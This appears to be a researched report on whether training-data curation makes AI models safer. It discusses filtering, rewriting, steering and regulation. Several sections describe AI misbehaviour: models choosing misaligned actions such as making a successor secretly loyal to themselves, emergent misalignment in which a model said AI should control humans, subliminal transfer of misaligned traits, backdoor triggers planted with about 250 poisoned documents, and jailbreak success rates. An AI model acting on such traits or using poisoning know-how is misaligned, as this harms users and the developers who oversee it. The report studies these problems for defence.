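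Here each *v* is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction the model uses for a concept. If the arrows for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine, which could damage its medical answers. With an overlap of 0.1, it would move only 0.1 units away from medicine.

Some overlap between concepts, or entanglement, is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the average entanglement can't fall below √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues trained such models and found that a concept that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, but became less entangled as they added examples of it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, adding 4chan text also made toxicity easier to detect from the model's internal activity.

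However, strong steering harmed general language prediction more in the model trained on 4chan. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model with weak steering was more toxic than the clean model with strong steering (20.1 against 13.3), although the weak steering did less damage to language. Li and colleagues also tried to break the models' safeguards with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

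A developer that runs the model on its own servers could use this approach and keep the steering switched on. The approach looks riskier for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can turn the steering off and will then have a more toxic model than if the developer had left 4chan out of the training data.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Curators have other options besides keeping a harmful document or deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several of these options on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used a language model and a smaller classifier to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model then rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or gave context. It turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone declines a harmful request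 and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included safety examples, and afterwards almost none of them complied with harmful requests. Because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, the team next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and repeated the test.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
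| --- | --- |
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning labels | About 8% |

Training the model on only the safest text made it slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than leaving all the harmful text in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful content if its training data contains none. But the filter removed even mildly sensitive documents, so the result may not apply to a filter that removes only the worst text.

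For the last row, the team inserted warning markers at random points in harmful documents, making up about 5% of their length. When the model writes an answer, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning was much less effective, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. This suggests that a model can connect a note with the text it describes if the note appears within that text during pretraining. Archivists who annotate offensive records might find that encouraging, but the protection also depended on the program that discards continuations, which a user of an open-weight model could remove.

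Li and colleagues included two older labelling methods in their comparison, which attach a toxicity score or a short description to each training text. These reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on the other. Labels can help, but how much seems to depend on the method and the test.

Rewriting training data can remove or change historical details, which would trouble an archivist. In one example from *Safety Pretraining*, a language model turned a web page describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The excerpt printed in the paper is gentle and condemns the killings, but it leaves out the town and the date. It also has the victims hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention. Small changes like these, repeated over 100 billion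 tokens of rewritten text, could teach a model a vaguer and less accurate history. A curator could reduce the risk by checking samples against the originals and recording which text a machine had rewritten.

The experiment tests these treatments and provides little evidence about human expertise. Maini and colleagues say in one place that GPT-4 labelled the 10,000 examples used to train their classifier, and in another that experts annotated them. In the procedure they describe, a language model assigns the scores. People reviewed documents from every score level by hand before writing the instructions for the rewriting, but nobody tested whether a historian or an archivist would have written better instructions.

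A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models that began receiving the rewritten text and refusals at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, the model that never received them, and so saw only safe documents, was the least safe of the four. With ordinary text generation, the safest models started with only safe text and got the additions after 20% or 60% of training. With the program that avoids the warning marker, adding them from the start worked best.

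Sam and colleagues used the same data and model size as before, so their result is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that the order of training data can affect safety, and a datasheet that listed only the sources would not record the order.

### Documents about how AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a possible problem that is harder to recognise than abusive text. The web has many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and few readers would think of removing them. A model trained on this material might learn that AI systems generally behave this way, and then do the same when told that it is an AI.

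To test this idea, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with other text. For two other models, they kept the original data and added documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set, AI systems facing a high-stakes choice behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly.

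The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, written by another language model, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, which let the team test whether the effect would generalise. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against its developers' intentions.

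| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| AI discussion removed, with well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both produced the best scores. The good examples also worked on scenarios they did not cover. The bad examples had only a small effect, and none on those scenarios.

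Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the unfiltered model was close to chance, and the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was effectively guessing. These scores are not evidence that either model learned to prefer misaligned actions. The evidence is clearer that good examples taught a model which answer to expect from an AI system.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. Even with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, so the harm from those examples did not last. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with 4chan text, early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

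Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. The score on one science test fell further, from 85% to 74%. Developers may be able to avoid part of this drop by adding the documents late. When the team added them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the average fell to 47%. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had appeared throughout.

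The choice of documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues found that fiction about kind and reliable AI characters helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this is because much of a story is plot and scenery, or because the models were too small to apply a lesson from an everyday setting to a high-stakes one. Expertise could make a difference in this kind of decision, but the team did not examine whether people with different training would have chosen different documents.

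In the test, the models only picked between two written options. The team trained just one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The experiment doesn't show what a more capable model would do when it could act over many steps. PALMS, the earlier project in which a writer answered 80 questions by hand, also changed a model's behaviour by adding good examples, but during fine-tuning and on a much smaller scale.

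### Whether removal suits knowledge but not behaviour

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that removing text about hazardous biology left a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. They noticed that this seemed to conflict with the findings of Li, Maini and their co-workers, in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made a model less safe. They speculate that knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, they suggest, and can arise from almost any text.

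Filtering training data plausibly limits what a model knows more than how it behaves. A model that has never read the details of a laboratory method will usually have trouble working them out. But a model trained on a health forum can still insult a patient even if a curator has deleted every cruel post, because it can form insults from the forum's ordinary words.

The results support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Filtering the training data halved toxic output in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues and reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% in the one by Tice and colleagues, but both teams measured the effect before post-training. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on cleaner data was harder to improve afterwards, and Maini and colleagues found that theirs was slightly less safe after post-training and further fine-tuning.

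One reason may be that good behaviour sometimes depends on knowledge. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that it is harmful, and the strictest filters made models worse at recognising toxic text. On this view, removing data keeps a model from learning something, which protects people when that is how to make a weapon but not when it is how to recognise abuse.

No team has yet removed both kinds of text from the training data of otherwise identical models and compared the results. In the closest test, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. But those models were much smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and their filter covered many subjects instead of one, so the difference in results between the two papers may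 not come from the distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

If the hypothesis is right, curators should treat data differently depending on the harm it could cause. Deletion should work well for private details because, like dangerous knowledge, someone's address is precise and may appear in only a few documents. For cruelty or prejudice, it may be better to keep some examples with labels or context and add examples of better behaviour. However, none of these experiments tested private details, and a developer who keeps abusive text still has to consider the people it is about.

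### When each document looks harmless

All of these methods assume that someone, or some classifier, can tell which documents matter. Three findings from 2025 show that this can fail.

The first, called emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should control humans. The training examples didn't discuss these subjects. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

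A toxicity filter would pass all of those 6,000 examples, but a security specialist could spot the flaws. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, which is feasible. The specialist would also need to see the request beside the code, because the request determined whether the example did harm. These are good reasons to use subject experts in post-training and to keep related records together, as archivists do. Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about well-behaved AI would prevent emergent misalignment and found that they did not.

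Having experts read the data would not help with subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

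The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, which helps explain how it works. Two copies of a model start with the same parameters, so training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, tends to move its parameters in the direction the other's have already moved. The trait is passed on through this change in parameters rather than through the meaning of the numbers, so a person reading the numbers would find no sign of it.

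In the third case, someone plants documents on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The largest model needed no more than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much text. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

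Those documents would be hard to find by sampling. In a collection the size of Marin's, 250 documents are about one in 75 million. Ten full-time curators who together read a million randomly chosen documents in a year would have about a 1.3% chance of finding one. Automatic filters could do better if the planted text looked unusual. A filter that caught 90% would leave 25 documents, and even 100 did not work reliably in the experiments. But an attacker who expected such a filter could try to plant more documents or make the text look more ordinary.

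Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model something worse. By contrast, Tice and colleagues added millions of documents about badly behaved AI with little effect, possibly because a response to a rare phrase is more like a precise fact than a general tendency, and no other text in the collection contradicts it. If so, planted triggers count as knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, and removing the documents would work if anyone could find them.

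### Checking sources where reading fails

A document's provenance may be informative even when reading the document reveals nothing harmful. So far, judgments about whether provenance checks protect models rest mostly on inference.

Provenance records are most useful for text written by other models. According to Cloud and colleagues, subliminal learning depended on whether the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it shared an origin. Developers can't tell this from the text, but a provenance record can include it. They could then refuse data from any related model whose behaviour they didn't trust. The projects described above would have needed such records, because Maini and colleagues used one language model for their rewriting and Tice and colleagues used six to write their documents. In both projects, the models that wrote the text came from different families than the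 models being trained, so on present evidence the risk of subliminal learning was low. The risk is harder to judge for text copied from the web, since people seldom say which model wrote it.

Provenance checks can also reveal that data has changed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, warned that when a dataset consists of links, the linked material may have changed since the curator approved it. They recommended that publishers supply a hash of each file so that users can detect changes. Such changes could affect both LAION-5B and CommonPool. However, a hash will also fail to match if a website merely resizes a picture, and hashes can't help if the file was already harmful when the curator recorded it.

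Provenance provides much weaker protection for ordinary web text. A crawl records each page's address, but an address doesn't show who wrote the page or why, and many reputable sites publish text from strangers. A developer could accept only sources that a curator had vetted, but this would exclude most of the web, and a vetted source can still be compromised.

Concentrating the checks on the last stages of training may be more realistic. Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with a final stage of 1 billion tokens, which is about 740,000 documents at the average length in Marin's collection. Ten curators could read that many in around nine months, and could trace the sources much faster. These checks would protect a stage in which a little text can have a large effect, but they would not stop someone from planting documents in the earlier data.

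No one appears to have compared models trained on data selected by provenance checks with models trained on data selected by content alone. Researchers could compare the two methods using harmless planted documents like those in the poisoning experiments. One team would inspect the text and another the sources, with the same budget, and the organisers would count how many planted documents each team missed. If teams of archivists and teams of engineers tried each method, the experiment would also test whether curation training helps, which has rarely been tested.

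Emergent misalignment would probably be the hardest of the three problems to prevent this way. The flawed code could come from honest programmers and have a complete, accurate record of its origin, yet still make a model behave badly. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by testing the model after each batch of fine-tuning data. The provenance record would then show which batch to withdraw and whether any other model had trained on it.

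## How developers and regulators treat curation as a safety measure

Large AI developers say they filter training data for safety, but they publish little about how. To judge a safety filter, an outsider would need to know how much text it removed, how often it was wrong, how it changed the model, and who decided what counted as harmful.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters reused from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card's data section covers this in one sentence and answers none of the four questions.

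A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. If that meant dropping half the documents at random, it would rarely keep a fact from the model. A fact in three documents would have an 87.5% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact in ten would almost certainly survive. Downsampling mainly makes a subject less prominent, so any real gap in the model's knowledge would have to come from the filter.

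OpenAI documented its tests of the finished model much more thoroughly than it documented the training-data filter. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the model card lists the recommendations that OpenAI adopted and three that it declined, with reasons. The company could have published a similar list for the filter. The tests can't show what the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not report the same tests on a model trained without it.

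The newest models come with a public summary of training content, which EU law requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It states that measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, which leaves open whether OpenAI used all of them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither summary gives the amount of content removed, an error rate or a test of the filtering's effect, and neither identifies who set the criteria.

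Anthropic is similarly general in its descriptions of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" without any figures. Anthropic's researchers published measured results for an experimental filter in 2025, but a reader of the Opus 5 summary can't tell whether the company used that filter.

Google and Meta also publish summaries. AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these documents from A+ to F. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro scores C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra scores C+ and D+. Meta's summary for Muse Spark and Anthropic's for Opus 5 both score C and D+. The grades measure how well outsiders can understand and use a summary, so a developer could get a poor grade even if its data filter was excellent.

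OpenAI reports that it worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office and professional work for GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that OpenAI pays for subject knowledge when it wants a more capable model. It is unclear from the summary whether OpenAI consults specialists about what to remove from the training data.

### A pipeline that outsiders can inspect

The research institute AI2 publishes far more about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team filtered Common Crawl, the main source for its Dolma 3 dataset. A blocklist of words in web addresses removed roughly 1% of the pool. Rule-based filters as a whole removed 76%, and an English-language filter removed another 2.5%.

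The team also says that it took its blocklists from two earlier datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, so an outsider can trace part of the definition of an unacceptable website to the people who wrote it. The team tested another set of borrowed rules and found that only two improved the data, one of which targeted sentences with too many capitalised words. Those tests measured data quality, and the 1% figure measures how much the blocklist removed. Neither shows whether the filtering made the model safer.

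Publishing the software also lets outsiders test filtering choices themselves. *Dolma* (2024) describes the toolkit used to build the first Dolma dataset, which can filter for toxicity and personal details as well as quality. The paper estimates that running a standard set of filters over all 200 terabytes of the dataset's raw files would take five days on one large rented server. A critic who thought a toxicity threshold discriminated against a dialect could change the threshold, rerun the filter and compare the results.

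Full publication is less suitable for dangerous knowledge because a detailed blocklist could help someone work out what to search for. O'Brien and colleagues published their data and models, but they had chosen a relatively harmless stand-in for the real hazard. A developer with a more sensitive list could publish the amounts and error rates but show the list only to a regulator or an independent laboratory.

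### Duties to disclose and duties to curate

Most current rules are disclosure rules, which require a developer to describe its training data but not to curate it, even if the data is bad.

| Rule | What the developer must do | When it applies | Type of duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 53: training summary | Publish a summary of training content on an official template | New general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, older ones by 2 August 2027 | Disclosure |
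| EU AI Act: most advanced general-purpose models | Assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Risk reduction, by methods the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act, Article 10: high-risk systems | Manage the quality of training data and check it for bias and gaps | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | Curation |
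| California's AB 2013 | Post a high-level summary of training datasets | Since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure |

The template for the Article 53 summary is six pages long. Its three sections cover the provider and model, the sources of data, and how the provider processed the data, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The last section has a field for the removal of illegal content, where a general description is enough. It has no field for error rates or for legal but harmful material, such as most text about hazardous biology.

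Developers report the size of their data only in broad ranges. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover both Marin's 18 trillion tokens and a collection ten times larger. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that developers must also publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data. In the field for these sites, OpenAI and Anthropic describe types of website without naming any. A curator would learn almost nothing about whether a particular health forum was in the data.

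These omissions partly reflect the purpose of the rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. Someone could use it to challenge the inclusion of their work, but it would be of little help in judging whether a filter prevents harm.

The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation, which regulators can request. It must cover the data's provenance and how the data was curated, including cleaning and filtering, so regulators may see details that the public doesn't. However, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that some open-source models are exempt from documentation duties, provided they don't pose a systemic risk. Filtering has its clearest advantage in models that anyone can download,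 but some of their developers may never have to document it for a regulator.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside measures such as monitoring what users type and training a model to refuse requests. Companies that sign the Code must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Code does not prescribe a particular filter, and they can use other methods if those are good enough.

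Article 10 comes closest to a duty to curate. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine where their data came from and why it was collected, prepare it appropriately, check it for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its intended purpose. For example, the Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If the training records came from a company that had hired mostly men, the developer would have to look for the resulting bias and take suitable measures against it.

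The EU has postponed this duty, the most specific curation duty in the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to people in the state to summarize their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). One is whether the developer cleaned or modified the datasets, and why. A developer could answer that it removed harmful text to make the model safer, without saying how much it removed or whether the model became safer.

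None of these rules requires a developer to employ a trained data curator or to show that the people who chose its data were qualified. Article 10 describes much of a curator's work, but an engineer can do that work, and a lawyer can fill in the form that the disclosure rules require.

### Enforcement so far

Large developers were slow to publish their EU summaries. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The paper found five summaries, mostly from small or open projects, and four of them received a passing grade. This suggests that cost was not the main obstacle for the large companies.

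By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Those 46 included gpt-oss, whose model card is dated 5 August 2025, three days after the duty took effect. The highest grades still went to smaller projects, including models from the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and made its first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the regulator. In the other, the Commission asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. As Mondaq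 describes them, neither set focused on whether safety filters work.

Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, and noted that a request doesn't establish a breach. Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to publish a summary, but it is too early to say whether this will improve what developers disclose about filtering.

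The developer xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law violated its right to free speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. xAI appealed, and the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), so the law remained in force.

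### Whether to call curation a safety measure

Curation has a good claim to be called a safety measure because it acts before a model has learned anything dangerous, while safeguards added to a finished model have to control knowledge it already has. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card for gpt-oss that determined attackers could fine-tune an open-weight model to bypass its refusals, and that the company could neither add safeguards nor withdraw access after release. If curation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, every copy lacks that knowledge until someone trains it in, and experiments have shown that this can take much more training than removing a refusal.

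OpenAI made a more modest claim in its GPT-4o system card about the pretraining filters it later reused for gpt-oss. It called them an additional layer of defence and said that filtering alone can't address "nuanced and context-specific harms". That seems right, because a filter can remove instructions for making a weapon but can't anticipate every conversation in which ordinary medical advice would be dangerous for a particular patient.

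Filtering may also miss abilities that don't depend on any particular set of documents. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that any skill the model had in cyber operations probably came from its general capabilities rather than targeted training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suggests that Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Both accounts could be true, because leaving out specialised material may reduce a skill while general programming ability limits the reduction.

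Critics can reasonably object that outsiders can't verify that a filter works. If a model fails to answer a question about virology, the filter may have worked, but the model may also be too small to have learned the answer or may be refusing to give it. Fine-tuning can remove the refusal, but isolating the filter's effect requires training a second model on unfiltered data.

Training an unfiltered copy of a model for comparison can be affordable if the model is small. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model and just over a tenth of that for the smaller one. At about $4 per chip-hour, roughly the price implied by the protein-model experiments, an unfiltered copy would cost more than $8 million at the larger size and just under $1 million at the smaller. A large company could afford the smaller copy, although a filter's effect may change with model size. Few outside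 auditors could afford either, and they would also need the developer's data.

Another objection is that mistakes are hard to correct after training, but this is truer of some mistakes than others. If a filter wrongly removes papers on vaccine design, the developer can often add them in later training, as the relearning experiments suggest. Dangerous text that the filter missed is harder to remove, because the model has learned from it and methods for making a model forget are unreliable. The worst wrongful removals may be the ones nobody notices. Users will complain if a monitoring program blocks a legitimate question, but a user who gets a poor answer has no way of knowing that a filter removed the relevant paper from the training data.

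The word "safety" can also create false confidence. A hospital might read that a developer had filtered a model's data for safety and assume this covered bad medical advice, when the filter had removed only text about biological weapons. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling developers they may need extra safeguards for gpt-oss. Even within biology, one company's filter may make little difference if its competitors release unfiltered models. OpenAI found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss model on most of its biology tests, so an attacker could have used one of those instead.

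The most serious political objection is that developers or governments could use safety as an excuse for censorship. OpenAI (2025) describes in a privacy guide how it excludes whole websites known for illegal content or "harmful material". Deciding by website is efficient, and archivists do something similar. But a government could press developers to treat reports of police violence as harmful, and the resulting model would have less information about the subject, with no deletion notice for readers or journalists to see.

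OpenAI is more open about how it handles piracy. For GPT-6 Astra, the company used a US government list of websites that repeatedly infringe copyright as one signal of what to exclude. The owner of a listed site can find it on the list and object. The Astra summary mentions no comparable list for safety.

Dropping the word "safety" wouldn't remove the risk of censorship, because quality filters exclude much more text and attract less suspicion. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the rule-based filters together removed 76 times as much of the pool as the blocklist of web addresses did. A developer could suppress a minority's writing by calling it low quality. Publishing the filtering criteria and auditing what the filters remove would protect against this better than changing the label.

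On balance, a developer is justified in calling curation a safety measure when it names a particular hazard and reports a measured result. "We filtered the data for safety" is too vague for anyone to check. Others could test, and possibly disprove, a claim that filtering reduced a model's ability to explain specific laboratory methods and that the reduction lasted through a stated amount of fine-tuning.

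### What a safety case would contain

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer plans to publish an open-weight model and claims that filtering will stop it from helping untrained people carry out certain dangerous virology methods. A short safety case might look like this.

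| Claim | Evidence to document | Finding that would defeat the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team defined the hazard properly | A written policy on what to remove and keep, who wrote it, their qualifications and where they disagreed | Outside specialists identify a dangerous method that the policy omits |
| The filter finds the hazardous text | Precision and recall on documents that independent specialists collected and labelled | Recall falls on sources that the team didn't use to build the filter |
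| The losses are acceptable | The amount removed from each source, and a review of a sample by researchers, doctors and patients | Much of the removed text is vaccine research or patients' advice |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Tests of otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter | Both models do equally well |
| The gap lasts | The cost of restoring the knowledge with the best data an attacker could obtain | An individual can restore it cheaply |
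| The gap protects people | A trial with novices, including groups that use a search engine or another open model | Those groups do as well as people with the unfiltered model |
| The claim stays true | A named owner, a record of later training data and a date for review | Later training puts the removed subject back |

The second claim needs careful testing, because a random sample of the remaining text can easily miss rare documents. The team should also read documents that the filter scored just below its threshold, where misses are more likely, and measure recall on a separate collection of well over a thousand known hazardous documents.

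The developer could leave its list of dangerous methods out of the public version if an independent reviewer confirmed that the list exists and that the tests match it.

OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss would partly support two of these claims. The company tried to restore or increase dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, which is relevant to whether the gap lasts, and it compared the result with other open models. But it didn't publish the filter's error rates, a review of what the filter removed, or results from an unfiltered copy. The model's overall safety case might be strong, but most of the part that depends on curation would be missing.

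Even a complete safety case would not show that expert curators were responsible for any reduction in harm. To show that, the developer would have to train a third model, using a filter that its engineers had built without the curators' help.
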